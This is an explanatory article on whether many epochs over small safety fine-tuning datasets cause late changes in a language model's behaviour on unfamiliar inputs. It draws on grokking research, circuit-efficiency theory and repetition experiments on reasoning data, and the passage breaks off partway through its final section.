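# Late generalization shifts from many epochs on small safety fine-tuning datasets

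## What is a late generalization shift, and how would one see it?

A late generalization shift is a change in how a language model behaves on unfamiliar inputs that begins, or reverses, only after the model has nearly fitted its training examples. The idea applies mostly to fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained general-purpose model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning for safety typically passes over a few hundred or a few thousand examples several times. The later passes may only fix those examples more firmly in the model, or they may change how it treats requests that no example covers.

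### Fine-tuning on a small set of examples

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network that developers have trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are up to hundreds of billions of numbers. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers "Paris" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

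The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts together with the answers the model ought to give, and training makes those answers more probable. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss, which Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add up token by token. For an answer of $T$ tokens it comes to

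$$\text{loss} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T)$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the answer, given the prompt, $p_2$ is the probability it gives to the second token, given the prompt and the first token, and so on. A token adds a lot to the loss when the model gives it a low probability. The sum usually covers only the answer, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

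In safety work, the answers are often refusals. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early refusal set by drawing 2,000 questions at random from a public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of which were refusals, and checked them by hand. They also reworded the questions as instructions, so that a question about breaking into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide.

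Other datasets consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a practical reason for collecting them: people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The paper's method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score answers.

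Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, so many safety fine-tunes use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 (the narrow dimension of the small matrices) with layers about 4,096 numbers wide. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. LoRA doesn't change how many times training goes through the examples, so epochs are counted as described below.

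In each update, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. The program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and the developer may choose an earlier one instead of the last. Lambert notes that teams often try several learning rates and pick the checkpoint that does best on a set of held-out tests.

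### Three curves that can part ways

A developer who saves and tests a checkpoint after every epoch has three things to plot, and confusing them is the easiest way to misread a long run.

One is the fit to the training examples. Kopiczko and colleagues measure it by token accuracy, the share of answer tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. Training loss also measures this fit, but it keeps changing for longer. Once the right token is the model's top choice, accuracy on that token cannot improve, but the loss can still fall. A right token with probability 0.6 adds 0.51 to the loss, while the same token at 0.99 adds only 0.01. Updates therefore keep changing the weights well after accuracy has flattened out, and without these changes a late shift would hardly be possible.

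A developer can also measure the loss on held-out examples, which are similar to the training examples but kept out of training, such as more refusals from the same source. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls a plot of both training loss and held-out loss a generalization curve, and describes a wide gap between the two as a sign of overfitting. It defines early stopping as ending the run when the held-out loss starts to rise.

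The remaining curve is out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning what the model does on inputs that differ in kind from its training examples. To measure it, a tester has to let the model write answers and then judge them. Safety work needs at least two measurements, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses six held-out test sets. It reports how often the model gives a harmful answer on three sets of harmful requests, and how often it refuses on three sets of harmless ones. Bianchi and colleagues test for over-refusal with prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", which resemble dangerous requests only in their wording.

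Held-out loss is easy to compute, but it can be a misleading measure of behaviour because it scores the probability of one particular written answer. A model that declines a dangerous request in words unlike the reference refusal gets a high loss, even though it has done what the developer wanted. Held-out loss can also fall because the model has learned the style of the refusals, while the model still complies when somebody wraps the same request in a short story. For business tasks, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) plots held-out loss, judged quality on the task and general instruction-following as separate curves over the epochs.

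A late generalization shift is a change in how a model behaves on inputs that differ from its training data, occurring after the model has nearly fitted that data. To look for one, a researcher sets a threshold for "nearly fitted" in advance, finds the epoch at which training fit crosses it, and checks whether behaviour on the other inputs starts to change, or reverses direction, after that epoch.

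The threshold can be misleading when the training data repeats a few refusals. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, the refusal set pairs 80 harmful requests with only eight short refusals, so each refusal text appears ten times per epoch. A model can soon complete such a sentence perfectly from its first few words. Those first words determine whether it refuses or complies, but they are a small fraction of the tokens. Overall token accuracy could therefore be close to its ceiling while the model is still inconsistent about which requests it refuses. Accuracy on the opening tokens would probably be a better marker for data like this. For preference pairs, the natural counterpart is the share of training pairs on which the model favours the chosen answer.

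### The shapes a behaviour curve can take

If higher means better behaviour, there are at least five shapes to look for:

- The curve stays flat. Extra epochs cost computing time and change nothing that the tests can pick up.
- It moves steadily from the first updates, in either direction. It may still be moving after the model has fitted the examples, but the movement did not begin there, so this is not a late shift.
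- It stays near its starting level until the examples are nearly fitted, and then rises. Grokking, a delayed jump in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, is the best-known case.
- It falls and then climbs back, perhaps past where it started. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, call this dip-and-recovery. Anyone who tested only at the bottom would conclude that the training had done harm.
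- It improves or holds for a while and then gets worse, which is late deterioration.

The last two count as late shifts only if the turn comes after the model has nearly fitted its training examples, and published curves do not always show whether it has. For example, *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance on unfamiliar inputs starts to decline while performance on familiar ones is still improving. That decline is late in the sense used here only if the model had nearly fitted the training examples when performance on unfamiliar inputs peaked, which has to be measured separately.

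Most runs provide too few checkpoints to show any of these shapes. A single test at the end gives one point, and a dip takes at least three to show. A long flat stretch is also weak evidence that the behaviour has settled. According to Google's glossary, loss sometimes stays almost constant for many updates before it falls again, which gives a false sense that training has finished, and there is no reason to expect a behaviour curve to be more reliable. Most recipes also shrink the learning rate towards the planned end of the run, so a checkpoint from the third epoch of a 50-epoch run is not equivalent to the final checkpoint of a 3-epoch run.

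Test sets also have to be large enough to distinguish a shift from sampling noise. If the true refusal rate on harmless prompts is 20%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points on a test with 50 prompts and a little over 2 points on a test with 300. A five-point difference between two checkpoints on the smaller test is therefore no evidence of a shift.

### What changes when the number of epochs goes up

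In the glossary's example, a dataset of 1,000 examples is split into batches of 50, so one epoch is 1,000 / 50 = 20 updates. Three epochs are 60 updates, and 50 epochs are 1,000. The 50-epoch model has therefore been trained on each example more times than the 3-epoch model, and has also had about 17 times as many weight updates. If the two models behave differently on new inputs, either the repetition or the extra updates could be the reason.

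In general,

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{unique examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

and it follows that nobody can vary epochs and nothing else. With the batch size fixed, more epochs must mean either more updates or fewer unique examples. The useful experiments are the ones that choose which of the two to let go.

| Unique examples | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Examples processed, with repeats |
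|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 400 | 1 | 128 | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| 51,200 | 1 | 1 | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| about 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 640 | 20,480 |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 640 | 20,480 |
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 640 | 163,840 |

The two runs with 51,200 updates come from Kopiczko and colleagues, who call the total number of updates the update budget. One run trains on 400 examples for 128 epochs, and the other trains on 51,200 examples for one epoch. Because the budget is the same, extra updates cannot explain a difference between the resulting models, which leaves the trade between repeating examples and using more unique ones.

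The three runs with 640 updates come from Ren and colleagues. The two with a batch size of 32 make the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale. The run with a batch size of 256 matches the 2,500-example run in both epochs and updates, so comparing the two tests what more unique data adds when repetition stays the same. However, each update in the larger-batch run averages across eight times as many examples, which makes it less noisy.

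It is hard to vary repetition while holding the number of updates fixed for a safety dataset. To match 50 epochs on 1,000 refusals in batches of 50, a researcher would need 50,000 different refusals for the single-pass run, and a developer who had that many would not train on only 1,000. Changing the batch size is a partial solution. Sixty epochs with all 1,000 examples in every batch take 60 updates, the same as three epochs in batches of 50, but the larger batch also changes the noise in each update.

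### Why small safety datasets raise the question

Safety datasets are still small. The refusal set in *Before Retrieval Begins* has 160 examples, half of them harmless requests with ordinary answers, and training on it for three epochs in batches of 8 takes 60 updates. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety answers affects false refusals, uses 256 to 2,048 safety examples. *STAR-1* (2025) has about 1,000 for reasoning models. Good examples need careful writing and checking, whereas another epoch over existing examples takes very little compute at this size, so the number of epochs is about the easiest thing for a developer to change.

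The behaviour developers want lies mostly outside the dataset. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort support tickets can expect future tickets to resemble the training data. A refusal set, however, is a sample from a category that nobody can list in full, and the people most determined to get a harmful answer will use phrasing that the examples missed. *Before Retrieval Begins* tests its models on 296 harmful behaviours, none of which appear in the training set. A model that had only memorized its 80 harmful training prompts would not refuse these, and one that had learned to refuse any prompt containing an alarming word would also refuse harmless requests.

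Safety fine-tuning commonly runs for only a few epochs. Bianchi and colleagues train for four, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with over-refusal, uses three or four depending on the model. If behaviour on unfamiliar requests changed at the thirtieth epoch, for better or worse, neither training run would be long enough to show it. Bianchi and colleagues also choose their checkpoint by held-out loss, although they set out to improve refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

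## What does grokking show about moving from memorized examples to a rule?

Grokking experiments, in which very small networks learn arithmetic, provide the best evidence that a network can start to handle new inputs long after it has fitted its training examples. The held-out questions are of the same kind as the training questions, so grokking is a delay in ordinary generalization and is not direct evidence about requests that differ in kind from the training data. It is useful for safety fine-tuning because researchers have largely worked out why the delay occurs, so they can check whether a small fine-tune meets the same conditions.

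### The original experiment

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is also 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on half of the 9,312 possible division equations modulo 97 and kept the other half for testing. The network had about 400,000 weights and received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols indicated that 5 comes after 4.

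Accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved until about update 100,000 and took nearly a million updates to reach the same level. With batches of 512, an epoch took about nine updates, so the network had fitted its examples by roughly epoch 110 and learned the rule by roughly epoch 110,000.

The held-out loss rose between about update 100 and about update 100,000, then came back down. A developer who used early stopping would have kept a checkpoint from the first dozen or so epochs and concluded that this network could only memorize.

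Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to make the delay as dramatic as possible. They turned off weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Most of their other runs used weight decay, and with it the network needed less than half as many examples as with most other changes they tried.

The delay also depends heavily on how many different examples the network sees. In another task, combining permutations of five objects, when the network trained on about 25–30% of the table, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, a five-point reduction would make the median time five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared, and training and held-out accuracy rose together. On a few operations, the network never generalized within the update limit, even when it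 trained on 95% of the table.

The late rise in generalization within a single run could come from either repeating the examples or making extra updates. In the comparison across dataset sizes, the amount of unique data has a very large effect.

### What the network builds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered one of these networks, a single-layer model that learned to add modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every batch contained the whole training set, so each epoch was one update. Training accuracy reached 100% quickly, and held-out accuracy approached 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

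The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, it works as follows:

1. It converts $a$ and $b$ into positions on a circle by looking up $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. It multiplies and adds these to get the position of the sum, using the school identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and its counterpart for the sine.
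3. For every candidate answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This equals 1, its maximum, when $c$ is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to score each candidate.

A single frequency would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a multiple of 113. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, it scores about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

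Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, and removing everything except the five made it lower. They then did the same with earlier checkpoints. The loss on the training pairs without the five frequencies shows how much the network still relies on memorized answers, while the loss with only those frequencies shows how well it has learned the rule.

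These measurements divide the run into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training examples without using the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the rotation mechanism and relied on it more and more for its training answers, while the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the leftover memorized answers, and held-out accuracy jumped only in this phase.

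So the rule was forming for 8,000 epochs while the network's answers showed no change, which is another reason to distrust a flat behaviour curve. Developers can't solve this problem with the same two measurements, though, because the measurements require knowing the final mechanism in advance, and nobody has a comparable description of how a large model decides to refuse.

### Why a rule can displace memorized answers

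In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the network moves away from a solution that already gets every training example right. Loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, and greater confidence takes larger raw scores, or logits. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Over a long run, these two pressures favour whichever internal mechanism produces the largest logits for a given weight norm, or overall size of the weights. Varma and colleagues call this mechanism more efficient.

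"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking requires one mechanism that generalizes and another that only memorizes, with the generalizing one more efficient but slower to learn. A small simulation with these conditions reproduced the familiar delayed drop in test loss. When the generalizing mechanism was made less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both mechanisms were equally quick to learn, it fell at once.

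Dataset size matters because a memorizing mechanism has to store each new example, while a rule that already predicts the new example does not have to change. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit, while networks that had learned the rule needed the same norm at every size. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which memorization and the rule are equally efficient, meaning that they need the same norm to reach a given logit.

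Some invented numbers make the consequence concrete. Suppose memorizing costs 2 units of weight norm per example and the rule costs 500 units in total, however many examples there are. The rule is cheaper only when

$$2 \times \text{unique examples} > 500$$

which means above 250 examples.

| Unique examples | Epochs | Examples processed, with repeats | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Cheaper |
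|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 200 | 500 | memorizing |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 200 | 500 | memorizing |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | neither |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | the rule |

The last three rows have the same number of updates at a given batch size, and only the number of different examples determines which solution is more efficient. Repeating examples gives the optimizer more time without making memorization less efficient. Above the critical dataset size, that time can allow a slowly forming rule to develop. Below it, extra epochs need not produce the rule, because a network that has memorized 100 examples already has the more efficient solution. The efficiency of memorization doesn't fall this regularly in real networks, but the argument only requires that it fall with each new example.

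A flat held-out curve at epoch 50 may mean that the run is too short or that the dataset is too small. Training for another 50 epochs on the same examples does little to show which.

Varma and colleagues predicted from the critical size that a network that had generalized would stop doing so if it was trained further on too small a dataset. Nobody had tested this, so they trained a network on every equation until it was perfect, then continued training on only a subset of those equations, with no wrong answers added. When the subset was well below the critical size, accuracy on test equations fell from near-perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The subset size at which accuracy collapsed did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, also as predicted.

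They also looked for networks partway between the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy long after fitting the training set. Others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

Ungrokking is probably the more relevant result for safety fine-tuning, because both start with a network that already has general abilities and train it further on a small dataset. The experiment suggests that a late change in such a run could easily be for the worse. But the comparison is loose, because the arithmetic network had one task and trained to convergence, while a language model has many mechanisms of varying efficiency. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of the sharp jump requires two well-separated groups of mechanisms with none in between, which they do not expect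 in realistic settings.

### A proof, and what weight decay does to the delay

For one simple model, mathematicians can now prove the whole sequence. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, study ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features to the data and adds a penalty on large weights. The penalty plays the part of weight decay. Their model has many more weights than training examples and starts from random weights. They prove three stages:

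- The training error soon falls below any chosen small threshold.
- The error on new data stays high long after that.
- The error on new data eventually falls below the threshold too, provided there are enough training examples.

The reason is easy to see in this setting. Part of the weight vector affects the model's answers on the training examples, and gradient descent corrects that part quickly. The rest has no effect on any training example, so the data never corrects it. It stays close to its random starting value and spoils the predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay reduces it. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, its size after $t$ updates is

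$$\text{starting size} \times (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

In the main experiments, where $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.0001, shrinking the leftover part to a tenth of its starting size takes about 23,000 updates. With a tenth of the weight decay, it takes about 230,000. The time to fit the training data hardly changes, so the delay grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With no weight decay, the leftover part of this model would never shrink.

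Results for deep networks are less consistent. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization, but the most famous grokking run had none. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights grokked addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0, where the penalty was too strong for the network to learn. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that, for a given setup, grokking occurs when the weight norm has fallen to within a few percent of a fixed value. The learning rate mostly changes how long this takes. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also reports longer delays with weaker penalties or smaller learning rates, for several kinds of penalty.

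However, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, get grokking with zero weight decay and a rising weight norm when a network learns from the output probabilities of another network that has already grokked. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which the delay can persist without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that grokking without weight decay leaves their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a weaker built-in tendency in the same direction as weight decay. Weight decay does not seem strictly necessary for grokking, but it seems to make grokking faster and more reliable, and grokking without it is often very slow.

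### From arithmetic to language

Zhu, Fu and colleagues looked for a critical dataset size outside arithmetic in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024). They first reproduced the pattern on addition modulo 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 training examples, held-out accuracy stayed below 50%. Near the critical size, the network memorized its examples within 500 updates and generalized fully after about 3,500. With more data, it did both within about 500 updates.

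They then trained one-layer networks from scratch to tell positive from negative film reviews. To get any delay, they multiplied the starting weights by ten and used a small weight decay. Training accuracy came close to 100% while held-out accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. At around 350,000 updates, held-out accuracy jumped to about 87%. If the run used all 21,072 training reviews, that was more than 2,000 epochs. The change from too little data to enough was smoother than in arithmetic. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, cutting the training data to a tenth reduced performance by only about 5%.

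The same study includes an experiment labeled instruction tuning, but it is not close to safety fine-tuning. The data come from a collection of written instructions, but the task is to classify medical questions, and the network is again a one-layer model trained from scratch on up to 6,500 examples. As the dataset grew, generalization went from slow to rapid, with a good deal of fluctuation. This supports the idea of a critical dataset size for messier text, but it doesn't show how a pretrained model would behave, since such a model already has most of what it needs for the task. Because the experiment mainly varied the number of unique examples, it also doesn't show how repetition would affect training on a fixed set.

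"Memorize first, generalize later" is also too simple. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to compare two five-letter strings of the genetic letters A, C, G and T. The answer is a 6 × 6 table of scores computed by a fixed sequence-alignment procedure. They added four random binary digits to each training answer and kept them the same throughout training. Unlike the table, these digits follow no rule and can only be memorized, so accuracy on them measures pure memorization as training proceeds.

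With small datasets, the network fitted the tables and the suffixes at about the same pace, and held-out accuracy stayed low. With larger ones it got the tables right before it had memorized the much shorter suffixes. Early in learning, the accuracies were related roughly by

$$\text{tables, training} \approx \text{tables, held-out} + \text{suffixes, training}$$

For instance, if the network got 50% of its training tables and 20% of the suffixes right, it would get about 30% of new tables right. So the network was learning the rule while memorizing examples, and the partial rule was already helping it fit the training set. Suffix accuracy kept rising after table accuracy levelled off. However, the suffix is a separate target, so the sum of suffix and new-table accuracy is a rough diagnostic and doesn't show which individual tables the network had memorized.

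Anyone looking for a late shift can't conclude from high training accuracy that memorizing came first or that it is over. Accuracy may be high partly because the network has already learned some of the rule.

So and colleagues also found that more data can slow learning down. Their networks reached high held-out accuracy in the fewest updates with an intermediate number of examples, and larger datasets took more updates. For a fixed number of updates and a fixed batch size, each example in a smaller dataset is repeated more often, so the networks learned faster from repeated examples than from additional unique ones, as long as they had enough examples to generalize from. Three-digit multiplication showed no comparable slowdown in the main experiment.

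Their explanation is that small samples contain accidental regularities that make it easier for the network to start learning. They tested this on a simpler puzzle, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones depends on its two neighbours in the previous row. The network learned faster when they deliberately biased the training rows, even though the test rows stayed unbiased. They have not measured such regularities in the alignment task itself. Accidental patterns also may not help with refusals, where a developer may want the model to avoid shortcuts such as reacting to an alarming word.

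It is less certain whether any of this happens in large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had not yet succeeded. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) explains that the idea does not transfer directly to pretraining because pretraining text repeats little and contains no fixed set of questions for the model to fit, so there is no matching held-out set.

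They built a substitute from a grammar test that pairs each correct sentence with an incorrect one. One pair differs only in "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the model's training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 updates and tested them every 100. In the main model, which has 60 million weights, exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 updates earlier than unexposed pairs on five kinds of grammar. Splitting the pairs at random did not reproduce these lags.

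This effect is much milder than the thousandfold delay in modular division. It also arose without repeated passes over the data, since the run covered only about 200 million tokens of a far larger collection and the extra updates brought new text. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 grammar datasets and kept those in which a change was measurable within 2,000 updates, so the result does not show how common such lags are. Even for an unexposed pair, the model may have seen the same grammatical rule with different words. Word frequency is another possible explanation, because phrases that occur word for word in ordinary text probably consist of more common words, which may be easier for the model whether or not it has memorized anything.

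### What differs in a safety fine-tune

A pretrained model starts from learned weights instead of random ones. Singh and colleagues took a network that had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113 and trained it on the same operation modulo 107. It generalized to the new task without the usual delay, but quickly lost the old one unless the training included a method for preserving it. When they gave it fewer examples than a randomly initialized network needs, part of the delay returned, but the late rise in accuracy was from about 92% to 100% instead of from near zero.

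In the invented example, prior knowledge reduces the number of units the rule needs, because a model that can already recognize a dangerous request only has to connect this ability to refusing. If the connection needs 50 units instead of 500, the rule needs fewer units than memorizing once there are at least 26 examples. The model may also learn the rule quickly, in which case there would be no visible delay before it generalizes. The efficiency account therefore suggests that much of what a refusal set can teach a capable model will appear early in training.

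Fine-tuning runs are also short. *Before Retrieval Begins* used 60 updates, and even 50 epochs over 1,000 examples in batches of 50 take only 1,000. Jumps in the arithmetic networks came after thousands of updates, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. A pretrained model may well need fewer, but such short runs leave very little time for the slow clean-up phase in particular.

That phase depends on weight decay, which does almost nothing at typical fine-tuning settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) fine-tunes its smaller models for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and gives 0.1 as the standard weight decay for pretraining. With these values, the common optimizer AdamW shrinks every weight by one part in a million per update, which is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. That adds up to 0.006% over 60 updates and 0.1% over 1,000. Nanda and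 colleagues used settings that shrink weights by one part in a thousand per update. In their network, a weight that no example affected would have lost about three quarters of its size by epoch 1,400, when memorization ended.

Stronger weight decay would not necessarily bring the benefits of grokking to a fine-tune. In the ridge-regression proof, the part of the model that the training data does not affect is random noise, so removing it helps. In a pretrained model, that part holds much of what the model knows, and weight decay could remove this knowledge.

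With LoRA, weight decay acts only on the small added matrices, so it moves the model back towards the version it started from rather than moving all the weights towards zero, as it does in the arithmetic networks. Power and colleagues found that weight decay towards the starting point also helped, though somewhat less than decay towards zero, but their starting point was a random network. For an adapter on a pretrained model, weight decay favours the solution that departs least from the original model's behaviour. If the original model complied with harmful requests in some unusual format, and no training example uses that format, weight decay does not push the fine-tuned model to refuse them.

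The most important difference is that a refusal set has no single correct rule. Modular addition has one right way to fill in the table. Many different policies fit the same 1,000 refusals, and the efficiency argument points to the cheapest of them, which is not necessarily the one the developer had in mind. Suppose that refusing any prompt with an alarming word costs 100 units, and that judging whether the request is really harmful costs 500. The word rule then wins, unless the data contradict it. Each harmless training request with an alarming word in it is an exception that the model has to memorize, at 2 units apiece. The better rule becomes cheaper only when

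$$100 + 2 \times \text{exceptions} > 500$$

or above 200 such requests. By this reckoning, the number of different examples that separate the intended rule from its shortcuts matters more than the size of the dataset, and going over the same exceptions again changes nothing in the sum.

Memorizing an exception can also distort what a model learns about similar cases. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study models that learn a ranking from neighbouring pairs (A above B, B above C) plus one pair that contradicts it. A model that represents each item separately learns the ranking but cannot store the exception, while one that represents only whole pairs memorizes them all but does not generalize. A model that combines the two kinds of representation can do both, but the exception tends to reverse the order it has learned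 for nearby items. They also fine-tuned pretrained language models on such rankings and found that the models generalized by the rule but made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts. A model trained on a refusal policy with many exceptions could make similar mistakes on requests that closely resemble the ones it has memorized.

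## Does repeating a small fine-tuning set improve abilities outside it?

Repeating a small fine-tuning set often improves reasoning on problems outside it. Two research groups found in 2026 that a model can do better on unseen maths and science problems after many passes over a small set of worked solutions than after one pass over a much larger set, even with the same number of updates. Most of the improvement comes before the model has fully memorized its examples, and much of it comes from learning to finish an answer. The best evidence that abilities keep improving after training performance levels off comes from reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers to learn from.

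### Many passes over a few examples

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned models on long chains of thought, which are solutions that include the reasoning, often thousands of tokens of it, before the answer. The examples came from a public collection covering maths, coding, instruction following and general conversation. They drew training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, with each set contained in the next, and trained on them for 1 to 256 epochs, with at most 51,200 updates. They tested the models on AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

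The table shows the models that used the whole budget. Accuracy is the average over GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

| Unique examples | Epochs | Token accuracy, Olmo3-7B | Accuracy, Olmo3-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 25,600 | 2 | 78.8% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
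| 6,400 | 8 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 800 | 64 | 100% | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 400 | 128 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B reached 38.8% accuracy after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17.2% after one epoch on 51,200 examples. The share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts rose from 40% to 74%. Even the worst repeated run, Qwen3-4B with 400 examples, beat the single pass over 51,200.

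If anything, the setup favoured single-epoch training, because Kopiczko and colleagues tuned each model's learning rate on that run. They list only one random seed, so a gap of a point or two between neighbouring rows means little, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

With the number of updates fixed, models that get more repetition also get fewer unique examples. Another experiment in the same study makes it possible to examine the two separately. It trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with two budgets.

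| Unique examples | Epochs | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 13.3% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 | 22.1% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 | 35.5% |
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 | 26.1% |

The gain comes mainly from repeating examples rather than from more updates alone. Starting from one epoch on 6,400 examples, quadrupling the updates added 2.7 points when the extra updates used new examples and 13.5 points when they repeated the same ones. Starting from four epochs on 1,600 examples, new examples added 2.0 points and repeats added 13.4. Training for 6,400 updates on 400 examples also beat 25,600 updates on 25,600 examples by a wide margin.

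Unique data mattered more after enough repetition. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 examples added 9.4 points. But when the solutions came from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, the same increase in data added only 0.2 points, although repetition still helped.

In pretraining, Kopiczko and colleagues note, a few passes over the same text reduce the loss nearly as well as fresh text does, but the value of further passes drops sharply. When larger models were fine-tuned on long reasoning examples, by contrast, the gains continued to somewhere between 16 and 64 epochs. Most published recipes for reasoning models use far fewer. Kopiczko and colleagues list several that use two to five epochs and one that uses 15.

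### Where the gains stop

The study doesn't show whether the improvement came in a delayed jump. Each row of the first table is a separate training run with its own learning-rate schedule, rather than a checkpoint from one long run. Because the table gives only final scores, the 32-epoch model may have improved steadily from its first pass or jumped near the end.

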